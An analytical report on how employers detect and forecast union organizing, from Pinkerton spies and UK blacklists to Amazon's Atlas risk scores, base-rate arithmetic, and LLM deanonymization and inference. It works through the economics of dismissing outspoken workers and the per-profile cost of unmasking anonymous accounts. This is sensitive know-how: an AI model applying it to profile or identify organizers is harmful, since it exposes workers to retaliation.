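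Employers' filing rate was also low in 2024, though Funk's figures conflict. He testified that employers had filed only 43 percent of the 269 reports due, but also that 153 employers had filed and 116 had not, which would be 57 percent. On either count, at least 43 percent of the reports were missing. Unions, which file annual reports under the same law and also face no fines for lateness, filed 83 percent of theirs on time in 2023. The office systematically follows up on late union reports, but Funk's group knows of no similar effort with employers.

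*The Forgotten Law*, a House subcommittee report, concluded as early as 1984 that the Labor Department had "abdicated its responsibility" to enforce the reporting rules. The head of the enforcing agency had testified that his staff routinely compared consultants' initial reports with their annual ones, but he admitted under questioning that they had started doing so two days before the hearing.

### Britain's blacklist regulations

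British employers had used private blacklists for decades. Barrow's *The Employment Relations Act 1999 (blacklists) regulations 2010* describes the Economic League, a now defunct organization whose database let employers check job applicants' union ties and political opinions. In 1999 Parliament gave ministers the power to ban such lists, but they used it only after the 2009 raid on the Consulting Association. theHRDIRECTOR's *Regulations in force outlawing union blacklisting* reports that the man who ran the association's blacklist was fined £5,000 for a data protection offence, less than any two of his client firms together had paid him each year.

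The UK's *Employment Relations Act 1999 (Blacklists) Regulations 2010* made it unlawful to compile, use, sell or supply a "prohibited list". A list is prohibited if it contains details of past or present union members or participants in union activities, and was compiled so that employers or employment agencies could discriminate against them. There are exceptions, including one for people who use a list to expose blacklisting.

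A worker who is refused a job because of a prohibited list can complain to an employment tribunal. If the facts suggest blacklisting and the employer offers no other explanation, the tribunal must find against the employer. This helps workers a good deal, because usually only the employer knows why it turned them down. Ost, a lawyer writing in *Personnel Today*, puts the normal minimum award at £5,000. Workers can instead sue in the ordinary courts, where compensation has no upper limit. According to the official explanatory note, they can also seek an order there to stop the list.

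But no agency enforces the regulations, so a worker has to discover the list herself. She must complain to a tribunal within three months of being refused a job, unless the tribunal decides that a later claim is fair. Many people on the Consulting Association's cards would have missed that deadline by years. The definition also leaves out lists of people who have never joined a union but seem likely to, although the government expects to extend the rules in 2027 to cover lists made by predictive technology.

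### What ended open labor spying?

Agencies such as Pinkerton stopped openly selling spies in the late 1930s, and the timing is good evidence that the ban in the National Labor Relations Act mattered once it was enforceable. General Motors was still paying detective agencies a year after the act passed, and many employers expected the Supreme Court to strike it down. The Court upheld the act in April 1937, and Pinkerton's board resolved to leave the business that same month.

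The Senate hearings took place at the same time, however, so it is impossible to tell from the dates how much of the effect came from the law and how much from the hearings. Publicity clearly hurt the agencies, which had destroyed records to avoid it. Employers still dislike exposure. Officials told the Inspector General that some employers fail to file reports because they do not want workers to see them as anti-union.

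Union strength is a weaker explanation for the decline of labor spying. General Motors did recognize the auto workers' union two months before Pinkerton gave up labor spying, and a company gains little by finding the organizers of a union it already bargains with. But if strong unions had kept spies away, spying should have revived as private-sector unions shrank, and there is no sign that agencies have gone back to placing thousands of operatives under false names.

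Employers may have had less need of labor spies. In 1959 Congress still thought it necessary to require reports from anyone an employer paid for information about workers in a dispute. Sixty years later, the Northeast Center used a consultant and its own managers to find out who supported the union. Together, the hearings and the Supreme Court's ruling probably ended the open trade in spies, but employers went on detecting organizing by other means.

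## What do employers use today to detect or predict organizing?

The best-documented system in use today is Atlas, which Amazon uses to estimate how likely workers at each of its warehouses are to form a union, strike or otherwise disrupt work. Details came out in 2026 through a dispute between the company and Unifor, the Canadian union that represents workers at Amazon's warehouse in Delta, British Columbia.

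Unifor accused Amazon of unfair labor practices and asked the province's labor board to consider four internal documents that Amazon used partly to train managers. *Documents reveal how Amazon managers are trained to spot union activity* (Sagan, 2026) reports that the union hoped they would show hostility to unions. Amazon objected that they were legally irrelevant, and in May 2026 the board excluded them because Unifor's complaints had not mentioned training. The ruling concerned relevance, so it does not cast doubt on the documents' authenticity. *How Amazon Busts Unions, In Its Own Words* (Fong, 2026) adds that they came out in public hearings without a sealing order. Unifor then gave them to journalists. The documents date from 2024, and Amazon may have changed Atlas since.

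### What goes into Atlas

Atlas combines what Amazon calls "hundreds of data points" about each site. *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers* (Rosenblum, 2026) gives the fullest account of these data points. Rosenblum and Fong, colleagues at a labor research center, write openly from the unions' side, but Sagan, a reporter for a Canadian business news outlet, describes the same ranking of sites.

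Many of Atlas's data points are ordinary business records, such as how long workers stay, how many leave, which training they have completed, how they rate their managers, and how often they get hurt, from first-aid cases to serious injuries. Others describe conditions in and around the site, including the local minimum wage, the local economy, the temperature inside and outside the building, and the distance to any other workplace with union activity.

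Amazon also analyzes what workers write. It asks them a question on their screens every day, runs an electronic bulletin board called Voice of the Associate, and follows outside forums such as Reddit. Software picks out common keywords and phrases, and Atlas records how many people reacted to a comment and whether they agreed with it. In the documents, Amazon tells managers that this allows a "deep dive into the worker population driving the discussion".

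Finally, managers record any organizing they notice as "employee relations events", and each event gets a severity score. High-severity events include signing union cards, protests, work stoppages, sickouts (workers calling in sick together) and groups of workers bringing demands to management.

Atlas therefore mixes detection with prediction. It includes both organizing that a manager has already found, such as a signed card, and reasons somebody might start organizing, such as a hot building.

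Suppose a warehouse has a very hot July. First-aid cases rise, a complaint about broken fans gets 60 upvotes on the bulletin board, and workers at another company's depot ten miles away begin a union drive. Atlas registers all three kinds of change, and together they might lower the site's score from 340 to 290. (The numbers are invented, because Amazon has not published the weights.) Head office would then treat the warehouse as high risk before any worker there had thought of organizing.

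### From score to response

Amazon calls the result a Labour Continuity Score. It runs from 100 to 900, with lower scores meaning higher risk. Breese (2026), in *Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses*, notes that Amazon describes higher scores as "better" for its leadership.

Amazon then sorts its sites into five tiers, from Tier 5 ("no immediate perceived risk") to Tier 1 ("future activity is imminent"). Despite that description, Tier 1 is for sites where workers are already signing cards or campaigning, according to Fong, and the forecasting model only moves sites among Tiers 2 to 5. Tier 2, for scores between 200 and 300, holds the sites that Amazon expects to reach Tier 1 eventually. Sagan writes that a spike in negative comments on the company's feedback platform and Reddit could put a site in Tier 2.

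The documents list 16 warehouses in Tier 1, two in England and 14 in the United States and Canada, including the Delta warehouse and Amazon's main North American air hub. News coverage has concentrated on these 16, but they are poor examples of prediction. Workers at one of them, near Coventry, had already gone on strike in January 2023, so Amazon had little need for a model to identify that site. The real forecasts are in Tier 2, and judging them requires knowing how many of those sites later organized and how many did not.

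Amazon also compares each site's score with the previous month's. LDJ5, a sorting center on Staten Island, New York, had the words "Risk Increase" next to its name in a red box. The spreadsheet listed what workers there were unhappy about, including bathroom breaks, rest breaks, equipment, temperature and management, and noted that "internal activists" were organizing. The site is across the street from JFK8, where Amazon workers voted for a union in 2022, and Atlas counts such proximity as a risk.

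Amazon's response depends on a site's tier. Breese quotes a passage in which Amazon says the tiers can "inform staffing decisions, resource planning, standard actions". The spreadsheet recorded the threat at four of the Tier 1 sites as serious enough to justify sending the "rapid response" team. Rosenblum writes that the team's members travel between Amazon sites to counter organizing.

Local managers do most of the other work. In the same training material, Amazon tells them to look for "informal leaders", meaning workers whom their colleagues listen to, and to talk to these workers often in the hope that they volunteer useful information. Amazon hopes these workers will also pass on the company's points about unions. Managers hold one-to-one conversations from a script but try not to sound scripted, and they spend little time on people who will never change their minds. Amazon also tells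 managers not to threaten workers, interrogate them, promise them anything or spy on them.

Union organizers also rely on one-on-one conversations, but an employer that sees a low score can start having them before the workers do.

### Which parts of Atlas use AI?

The evidence that Atlas uses AI is stronger for some parts of the system than for others, though journalists often describe all of it as AI. Fong reports that Amazon uses machine learning to analyze the answers to its daily questions and summarizes them for managers. Rosenblum reports that AI finds the keywords and phrases in workers' comments. The score comes from what Fong calls a mathematical forecasting model, which could be a machine-learning system or a simple weighted sum.

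The text analysis would also have been the hardest part to do by hand. In 1935, a few clerks could have tabulated injuries, wages and turnover for each General Motors plant. But if 3,000 workers each wrote a sentence or two a day, one person would need more than eight hours to read a single day's answers at ten seconds each. Software does this for every site at once. The detective agencies also invented trouble to keep clients paying, an incentive that software lacks.

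Even so, Atlas, like the Pinkertons, cannot detect four or five workers talking in someone's kitchen. It can detect the complaints that led them to meet, but only if they made those complaints somewhere Amazon could read them.

### Amazon's reply

An Amazon spokesperson told Breese that Atlas covers "site/building level activity only" and that the company does not track individual employees' opinions, affiliations or union membership. The spokesperson said Amazon uses Atlas to learn where workers need more support and to deal with the issues they raise. Novara Media's *Amazon 'Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions'* (2026) reports that the company also denied using Atlas to counter union activity.

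The first part of this reply fits the documents fairly well, since the scores are for buildings and none of the journalists found a ranking of named workers. But the underlying data comes from individuals, and "the worker population driving the discussion" is a smaller group than a whole building. A manager who knows which shift is complaining about the heat and has orders to find its informal leaders will soon have names, whether or not Atlas stores any.

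The denial that Atlas is used against unions is much harder to accept. In the documents, Amazon defines Atlas as a "labour risk framework" for evaluating, among other things, "labour union targets". Amazon counts a signed union card as a severe event and keeps a response team for sites where workers are organizing. It would have little reason to do any of this if it only wanted to know where its workers needed support.

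### The Whole Foods heat map

Before Atlas, Amazon's grocery chain, Whole Foods, used a heat map to predict organizing, which became public in 2020 when Business Insider obtained internal documents about it. In a letter to the chain's chief executive that May, released by Senator Schatz's office (2020), five US senators wrote that the company rated each of its 510 stores on how likely the employees were to unionize. The measures included turnover, distance to a union office, employee "loyalty", racial diversity, calls to the human resources tip line and violations recorded by the federal workplace safety agency.

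The senators objected in particular to the use of the tip line. It was supposed to be anonymous, but a worker who called about a dangerous freezer would still have raised her store's union risk rating. Their letter relies on press reports, so it does not independently confirm the story. The evidence for the heat map consists of leaked documents that reporters described, while anyone can read the pages on Atlas.

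In another leaked memo, Amazon staff asked for money and personnel to buy mapping software called the geoSPatial Operating Console, or SPOC. It would have displayed about 40 data sets, including union activity at Whole Foods, the presence of local union branches and the flow of union grant money. The memo is described in an article posted by Rutgers SMLR, a university labor school. Because it is a budget request, it is better evidence of what those staff wanted than of what Amazon built.

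### Scores for individual workers

Amazon says it does not score people, but IRI Consultants, an American firm that helps employers oppose unions, reportedly has. Frerick and colleagues describe dossiers the firm compiled on hospital employees, which covered their personality, motivations, ethnicity, family background, spouse's job, finances, health, disciplinary history and union activity. The firm used this information to score how likely each worker was to organize or vote for a union.

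This would be a true risk score for a person, and it is far more intrusive than anything journalists have reported about Atlas. It also shows that prediction does not need much computing, since a consultant could compile such a file by asking a supervisor. The account comes from a January 2021 Vice article, which Frerick and colleagues summarize. They suggest that the consultants could have used the files to pick out workers whose money troubles made them easier to persuade, but they do not cite a case of this.

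Their account of HelloFresh, the meal-kit company, also comes from Vice, which drew on internal chat messages in November 2021. HelloFresh reportedly tracked social media posts about a union drive among its workers and flagged the posts to the platforms as spam. The drive was already public, so this involved no forecasting, but flagging a post could get it removed before undecided colleagues saw it.

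Other firms sell predictions of organizing. According to Frerick and colleagues, Perceptyx, which runs employee surveys for companies, combines the answers with sales, productivity and ethnicity data to predict which locations, teams and individuals are more likely to organize. They add that Littler, a law firm that represents employers, has used heat maps of "union vulnerability", and that data brokers registered in California and Texas sell information on union activity. They found no definite link between the brokers and anti-union consultants, although employers already buy from brokers for background checks. Much of the evidence on these products comes from marketing pages and articles from 2019 to 2021, which show what the sellers promised. It is unclear how many employers bought the forecasts.

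### Four uses of technology against a union drive

Finding organizers early helps an employer only if it acts on what it finds. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorts American employers' uses of digital technology into four tactics.

| Tactic | What employers do | Example | Instances found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Track workers or infer their views | Amazon watched workers' private Facebook groups | 33 |
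| Spacing | Keep workers from talking to one another | Employers used scheduling software to move union supporters to other stores | 19 |
| Screaming | Flood workers with anti-union messages | Amazon sent messages through the phone app it uses to manage staff | 24 |
| Scabbing | Replace workers who strike or organize | Boston University could use striking teachers' online course material | 19 |

They arrived at these tactics by studying union drives at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. They started with a few documents they already knew, then followed citations and searched the web, the labor press and National Labor Relations Board filings until they had 142. From their notes on these documents and their own experience as organizers, they drew up a list of five tactics. The first author then went back through the documents and marked each instance. They dropped the fifth tactic, stalling,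 because it appeared clearly only at Amazon.

The tactics reinforce one another. Workers who cannot talk on the shop floor turn to group chats and social media, where the employer can watch them more easily. The employer can then use what it learns to decide whom to separate.

The counts are little evidence of how common each tactic is, because Reiber and colleagues chose drives in which technology was already known to have played a part and left out documents that only repeated a familiar story. They also did not consider employers' statements, and the first author had helped to organize the Boston University drive. They disclose all of this. The classification is a good list of what employers can do with these tools, but an employer might dispute many of the individual instances. Starbucks, for example, denies closing stores because of unions.

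They are more cautious about prediction. They write that employers "likely have the ability" to tell which workplaces are at risk before serious organizing begins, and suggest that Amazon could respond with temporary improvements that it later withdraws. They give no example of Amazon doing so.

### How common are these tools?

No survey has counted the employers that predict organizing, and the nearest figures cover monitoring in general. Frerick and colleagues cite research in which more than two-thirds of US workers were electronically monitored in at least one way. Most of this monitoring is for other purposes, such as measuring output or preventing theft, but it means most employers already hold some of the data that a system like Atlas would need.

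They also cite surveys of union organizers, who reported electronic surveillance in 14 percent of union elections in 1999 and 32 percent in 2021. Both figures probably understate detection, and we can learn almost nothing about prediction from them, because organizers can only report what they notice. Garfield Hylton, a union member at the Coventry warehouse, learned of Atlas from his union in the autumn of 2026, about two years after Amazon listed his workplace in Tier 1. The surveys also leave out drives that ended before an election.

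*U.S. employers spend more than $1.5 billion annually on union avoidance* (Poydock, Wiggin and McNicholas, 2026) estimates that employers spend about $1.7 billion a year on lawyers and consultants for this purpose. The report was written for LaborLab and the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to unions. The total is an estimate because the law requires employers to disclose only a small part of the money. According to Fortune (2026), about $442 million of the total pays for help with anti-union campaigns rather than legal representation and counsel.

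Fortune also reports that workers and unions filed more than 3,200 election petitions in 2024. Divided by that number, the $442 million comes to roughly $138,000 per petition, though some of the money goes to campaigns that never reach a petition. Employers can spend far more on a single drive. Frerick and colleagues report that UnityPoint, a hospital in Iowa, spent between $20,600 and $34,000 a day on consultants. At that rate, a month would cost about $600,000 to $1 million.

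At those prices, an employer with hundreds of sites has good reason to want a forecast. If it could afford consultants at only five sites, it could use a ranking to choose them. Frerick and colleagues think the cost also pushes employers to rely on data they already own and hire fewer consultants. Amazon still reported spending $26 million on union consultants, excluding whatever it spends on Atlas and its own staff. The company told Fortune that it had invested more than $1 billion a year in higher pay and cheaper health care for its US warehouse and transport workers, nearly forty times the amount it reported spending on consultants.

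### The employers' case

Employers and their advisers argue that these tools mainly find problems that managers can fix. LRI Online, a consultancy that sells this kind of help, makes this argument in *Unions Are Building Workforce Intelligence. Are Employers Ready?* (2026). Personnel records can show that people are leaving one location unusually fast, a survey can show that a team does not trust its managers, and a complaints log can show that one supervisor causes three times as many complaints as anyone else. Employers can learn all of this without spying on a union meeting. If a manager then talks to the workers and solves the problem, the workers benefit at once and have less reason to want a union.

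LRI Online adds that unions are doing the same thing. Unions 21, a British think tank, has published a plan for union software that would map workplaces, identify activists and keep track of conversations with workers. An employer that does not know what its workers think would be at a disadvantage against a union that does.

The complaints at LDJ5 were about heat, equipment and breaks, which Amazon could have dealt with in a few weeks. Workers across the street at JFK8, by contrast, still had no contract four years after they voted for a union. LRI Online says data is useless until a supervisor acts on it, which is hard to dispute.

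A union-risk score is a poor guide to workers' grievances because several of its inputs measure other things, such as distance from a union office. Suppose two stores have the same turnover, injuries and number of complaints about equally bad managers, but one is a mile from a union office and the other is fifty miles away. On the Whole Foods measures, the nearer store would have the higher risk, so a company that followed the ranking would replace the manager there and might leave the other one in place. Workers at the farther store need help just as much, but they are less likely to organize to get it.

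LRI Online is open about this aim. It wants employers to give workers "a reason to stay out of a third-party relationship", meaning a union. An employer that only wanted to find grievances would lose nothing by removing the distance to a union office from its data.

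## How accurately can organizing be predicted?

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of any employer's union-risk score. HR Brew's *How companies use predictive analytics to get ahead of union drives* quotes consultants who make or use such forecasts, but gives no figure for how often they come true. The nearest evidence comes from forecasts of street protest and tests of what AI can infer from people's writing.

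### How a model learns from past drives

Suppose a company wants to predict which of its 1,000 sites will see a union drive in the coming year. From old records, it collects features of each site, which are measurable facts such as turnover, injuries and distance to a union office. It labels each site 1 if a drive began there in the following twelve months and 0 if none did. A program then searches for the weights on the features that best separate the ones from the zeros. The company applies those weights to this year's features to give every site a score, and treats sites above a chosen cut-off as at risk. A fair test uses data from a year that was not used to set the weights, because a model can fit the past almost perfectly and still fail on the next year.

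Some employers use scores whose weights are chosen by a person rather than learned from data. Matt Antonek, a consultant who has made union heat maps, told HR Brew that he combines measures such as turnover and managers' tenure, weights each as he thinks it deserves, and judges the store's condition from the result. His weights may be sensible, but only a check against later union drives would show whether they are. The idea predates the software. In the 1940s and 1950s, the retailer Sears, Roebuck tested its employees' attitudes in a program that Jacoby, a scholar of industrial relations, traces to the company's efforts to head off unions.

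Outside researchers have a harder time because they lack labels showing which sites have organizing drives. The public records cover elections, including the 28,823 used in *Do Unions Shape Political Ideologies at Work?* (2022), of which unions won 44 percent. The overview in *Framing Unionization on Facebook* (2025) shows that researchers have mostly used this kind of data to study what helps a union win, such as its size. But a site appears in these records only after its workers petition for a vote, so a model trained on them cannot learn what distinguishes a site with a drive from one without. Amazon has better labels than any university because its managers log signed cards and group complaints.

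### Why most alarms would be false

The base rate is how common an event is in the whole group. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 sites will have an organizing drive this year, a base rate of 2 percent. The model correctly flags 80 percent of these sites and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest.

| | Drive | No drive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

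Only 16 of the 114 flags, or 14 percent, are correct. There are 49 times as many sites without a drive as sites with one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags.

A seller could still truthfully call this model 90 percent accurate, since it is right about 898 of the 1,000 sites, but a model that never flagged anything would be 98 percent accurate. Forecasters therefore prefer to report precision, the share of flags that are right (14 percent here), and recall, the share of real drives that the model flags (80 percent). Raising the score needed for a flag usually improves precision and lowers recall. If the company flagged only the highest scores, it might catch 10 of the 20 drives and raise 10 false alarms.

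Scoring individuals accurately is much harder. If each site has 100 workers and five of them start each drive, 100 of the 100,000 employees are organizers. With the same error rates, the model would flag 80 organizers and 9,990 other people, so fewer than 1% of those flagged would be organizers.

### What a weak forecast is worth

Acting on a forecast that is usually wrong can still save an employer money if the response is cheap. Antonek advises managers to walk the floor, say good morning, talk about the football game and deal with the workers' biggest complaints. Suppose such a visit costs $500 and prevents one organizing drive in ten. Suppose also that a drive costs the employer $138,000, which is roughly what employers spend on campaign help per election petition. A visit to a site where a drive is coming then saves $13,800 on average.

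Andirin, Neggers and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of Repression*, derive the rule that a government should act to block a protest when the probability of the protest exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss avoided. The rule applies equally well to an employer deciding whether to visit a site. A visit costs $500 and the loss avoided is $13,800, so the cut-off is 3.6 percent. The average site has a 2 percent chance of a drive, so visiting every site would lose money. The flagged sites have a 14 percent chance, so visiting only those saves an average of about $1,900 for every $500 spent, even though six in seven of them would not have had a drive. Workers at those six lose nothing from the visit and may get a problem fixed, such as a broken fan.

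If head office dismissed the three most outspoken workers at each flagged site, 342 people would lose their jobs, 294 of them at sites where no drive was coming. An employer that counted only its own costs, and not the workers' lost wages, might still do it. If replacing three workers costs $15,000 and their dismissal always ends the drive, dismissing them saves the employer money on average when the chance of a drive is above 11 percent. At a flagged site the chance is 14 percent, so the employer would come out ahead before any legal costs.

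### Forecasts of protests and strikes

The best live test of forecasting collective action comes from EMBERS, a system funded by a US intelligence research agency that has forecast protests, strikes and other unrest in ten Latin American countries since 2012. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) explains that the system used news, blogs, tweets, food prices and exchange rates to issue alerts giving the date, the city, the kind of people who would take part and the reason. The alerts were scored independently of the developers, against a monthly catalog of real events that analysts at MITRE, a separate organization, compiled from newspapers. By the third year, precision was 87 percent and recall 79 percent, and alerts came an average of 9.8 days before the press reported the event.

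Little of this success would carry over to union drives. The catalog held hundreds of events a month, so the base rate was far higher than 2 percent, and an alert could count as a match even if some of its details were wrong. EMBERS also depended heavily on public announcements. One of its components looked for open calls to protest and worked out the date from phrases such as "next Saturday." That component produced about 68 percent of the alerts during the mass protests in Brazil in June 2013. Parties, unions and student groups that want thousands of people at a protest have to advertise the time and place, but workers starting a union drive try to keep it quiet.

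EMBERS did worse when it had no clear announcement to read. It missed the start of the Brazilian protests, which were set off by a rise in bus fares, and its forecasts improved only as the protests grew. In Mexico in 2014, protesters wrote December 1 as "#1Dmx", which the system did not recognize as a date. It forecast a nationwide event that day but missed the cities and the scale. It detected a Colombian truckers' protest over freight rates and fuel prices from the beginning, but overestimated the number of events on two days.

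Protests are easier to forecast once an uprising has begun. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) reports strong forecasts of the next day's protests during the 2024 uprising. The best predictor was recent violence against protesters, followed by measures such as the number of recent events and deaths, which are of little use before an uprising begins. *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises* (Soltani, Springman and Wibbels, 2025) lists two of the field's main problems as the rarity of crises and the difficulty of predicting when new ones will start, as distinct from predicting ongoing ones. An employer's tool would look similarly accurate if its tests included warehouses where workers were already signing union cards.

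Some forecasters publish their past accuracy, including the conflict-tracking group ACLED, which reports it alongside weekly forecasts for every country (*CAST methodology*). Those forecasts cover battles, explosions and attacks on civilians, but not demonstrations.

### What language models can infer from text

Before language models (AI systems that can read and answer in ordinary language), an employer could search messages for words such as "union" or pay somebody to read a sample. A keyword search would miss "a few of us are getting coffee Thursday to talk about the schedule". A language model can read every message and is likely to recognize that this one is about workers meeting to discuss their working conditions.

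Language models can also guess at opinions that people have not stated. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models on posts by 3,511 members of a debating site, who had stated their party, and about 2,000 Reddit users. They classed the Reddit users as Republican or Democratic by the partisan forum where their comments were popular. They measured success with F1, which combines precision and recall; random guessing would score about 0.5 and a perfect model 1. From a Reddit user's comments in a single nonpolitical forum, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0.61. When the researchers pooled its guesses about each person and kept only the most confident ones, it scored 0.80. On the debating site, pooling raised the score for nonpolitical posts only to 0.69.

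The gain from pooling matters for employers, who may hold years of a worker's messages. But the test was easier than an employer's would be, because half the people belonged to each party and the Reddit users were committed enough to win approval from fellow partisans. Opinions are also an imperfect guide to action. Martinez and Fiorito point out in *General feelings toward unions and employers as predictors of union voting intent* that many nonunion workers who think unions improve wages and conditions would still vote against one.

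Language models can also work out who wrote something. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They gave summaries of the users' posts, with names and links removed, to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 users, got 25 wrong, and mostly declined to guess at the rest. It cost $1 to $4 a profile, so an employer could investigate 1,000 anonymous accounts for $1,000 to $4,000. In 1907, a mine owner paid about that much, in the money of the time, for a single Pinkerton operative for a year.

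People who link their accounts are probably easier to identify than people who are hiding, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. But an employer has one advantage over the researchers, because it might have only a few thousand employees to choose from. In a second experiment, which matched LinkedIn profiles to forum accounts, the models found 68 percent of the matches among 1,000 candidates and 55 percent among 89,000, both at 90 percent precision. The amount of text matters more. When the researchers compared two sets of film comments by the same person, they linked the sets for 3 percent of people who had mentioned one film in both, and for 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. A single post complaining about bathroom breaks may therefore reveal little about who wrote it.

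The base rate matters here too. Lermen and colleagues write precision as

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of accounts whose owner is on the list of candidates, T is the share of those that the model names correctly, W is the share of those that it names wrongly, and F is the share of all other accounts that it names anyway. With the figures for the 1,000 sites (π = 0.02, T = 0.8, W = 0 and F = 0.1), the formula gives the same 14 percent.

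To be reliable about rare cases, a model needs a very low false positive rate, so it can flag very few cases. One account-matching study estimates that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, its method could find 9 percent of the matches at 90 percent precision. To do so, it could wrongly name no more than about one in a million of the accounts without a match. The study tested 5,000 such accounts, far too few to confirm a rate that low.

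### Can workers hide behind coded language?

Workers who suspect that software is reading their messages may disguise what they mean. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can detect such disguises, using 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Some posts were in plain language, and others hid their meaning behind misspellings, emoji, nicknames or hints, as people often do to get past moderators. Two trained readers marked the coded phrases. Given a list of eleven kinds of disguise, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether a post contained coded language 84 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for older methods that learn from word patterns. Finding the phrases themselves was harder, and the best model located 66 percent of them.

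Almost half of these posts contained coded language, because the researchers had sought out likely examples. If only 1 percent of a company's messages contained coded language, and the model classified 84 percent of both coded and ordinary messages correctly, about 5 percent of the messages it flagged would actually be coded. Most code on social media is also widely known. But if five workers agree that "bowling" means a union meeting, their messages about the meeting look like ordinary messages about bowling.

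Private codes stop working as a drive grows. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes a trade-off between being understood by a broad audience and escaping detection. Five friends can share a code that nobody else knows, but an organizer who wants to reach all 100 workers has to write something they will all understand, and a language model will probably understand it too.

### Too few drives, and talk that leaves no record

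Even with better reading, a model has few past cases to learn from. At 20 drives a year, a company with 1,000 sites has only 100 examples after five years, and the early ones may come from a different labor market. If a model had as many inputs as Atlas, and 200 of them were unrelated to organizing, about ten of those would pass the usual statistical test by chance, and a careless modeler would keep them. The model's accuracy would also be hard to measure with so few drives. A model that caught 16 of 20 drives last year might have a true recall anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent.

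Much organizing also leaves no written record. For example, organizers do what Reiber and colleagues call "power mapping", talking to coworkers one by one to learn who knows and works with whom. Google reportedly notified managers of any internal meeting with 100 or more employees, according to HR Brew, but such an alert would not detect a meeting of the first four or five employees to organize.

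Workers can also change what they write once they learn how the employer uses it. Firoozfar and colleagues note that people replace codewords when outsiders begin to recognize them. Similarly, workers could start answering "fine" to Amazon's daily questions because they know their answers go into a risk score. The answers would then no longer help the model predict organizing as they did in last year's data, and managers would stop hearing honest complaints about the heat.

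### How acting on a forecast spoils the next one

Suppose managers visit all 114 flagged sites and stop half of the 16 drives. Eight drives remain, so only 7 percent of the flags now seem right, although the forecast was as good as before. If the company retrains the model on that year's records, which include hot buildings with many complaints and no drive, the model gives heat and complaints less weight. The following year it may not flag such sites, in which case nobody visits them and the drives come back.

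The developers of EMBERS hoped its alerts would lead governments to respond to grievances. Muthiah and colleagues suggest that protesters may cancel if the response comes in time. The alert would then have been useful, but it would count as a false alarm.

Andirin and colleagues model how an opposition group adapts to a government that tries to predict protests. The group can announce a protest openly, which takes no resources, or plan it in secret, which takes some. The government looks for signs of either and blocks any protest whose probability is above its cut-off. A group that expects this never announces a protest, and plans one in secret only if that takes few enough resources. The protests that take place are therefore those the government thought fairly unlikely, so the more readily it blocks protests, the less predictable they become. The basic version of the model assumes that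 blocking always works, but another version allows it to fail. A government that used EMBERS in this way would soon lose the public calls to protest that EMBERS relied on.

Acting on a forecast can make it look more accurate than it is. Managers who know their site is rated high-risk will probably watch more closely and record more incidents, including ones a manager elsewhere would have ignored. If the company then tests the model against those records, the forecast will appear to have been right.

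An employer could measure the true accuracy of its forecasts by not visiting some of the flagged sites. If it left out 57 of the 114, chosen at random, it should expect about eight drives at those sites and four at the 57 it visited. Few companies would accept extra drives for a test, and a difference between eight and four could easily be due to chance. Even an employer with a thousand sites may therefore not know how accurate its forecasts are.

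## How does early detection change whether people act together?

A small change to a group, made early enough, can determine whether a hundred people act together or only one does. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed this with an imaginary crowd of 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before he joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

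If somebody with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins him because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would probably blame the riot on a crowd of radicals and the broken window on a lone troublemaker.

The general rule is short. If F(x) is the share of people with a threshold of x or less, and r(t) is the share who have joined by time t, then

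r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter meant the rule to apply to strikes as well. Workers pay close attention to how many colleagues have committed themselves, because it is risky to be one of only a few strikers. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

### Removing, moving or placating a few people

Suppose the thresholds in the firm of 100 also run from 0 to 99. If the employer dismisses the worker with threshold 5, only the five workers with lower thresholds strike, which costs the firm about $50 a day. If it dismisses the worker with threshold 80 instead, 80 people strike.

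Placating a worker can be as effective as dismissing her. If the employer fixes the complaint of the worker with threshold 5, and she now waits for 20 others to strike before joining, the strike still stops at five people. Moving a worker to another site is riskier, because her arrival could spread a strike there. If a second site has one worker with threshold 0, two with threshold 2, and one with each threshold from 3 to 99, only one person there would strike. If the company then transfers in a worker with threshold 1, all 101 people would strike.

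Most real workforces are probably less fragile than this. Suppose there are two workers at each threshold from 0 to 49. Dismissing any one person then changes very little. Before anyone has acted, the employer could prevent the strike by dismissing the two workers with threshold 0. If it waited until 14 people had joined, it would have to dismiss eight of them to hold back the next two, who will join only once seven others have.

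To do any of this, the employer needs to know which workers have low thresholds. But an employer with only a risk score for the site could fix the fans for everyone. If this makes each worker wait for one more colleague before joining, nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody starts. The same repair would fail after 14 people had joined, because 28 workers would still have thresholds of 14 or less. Early warning can therefore be very useful to an employer even when it doesn't identify individual workers.

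The same arithmetic makes organizing hard to predict. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people riot when the spread of the thresholds (their standard deviation) is just below 12.2, but nearly everyone does when it is just above. An employer that measured only the average could not tell these two crowds apart. Macy and Evtushenko credit Granovetter with shifting attention from a group's average interest in acting to how that interest varies within the group.

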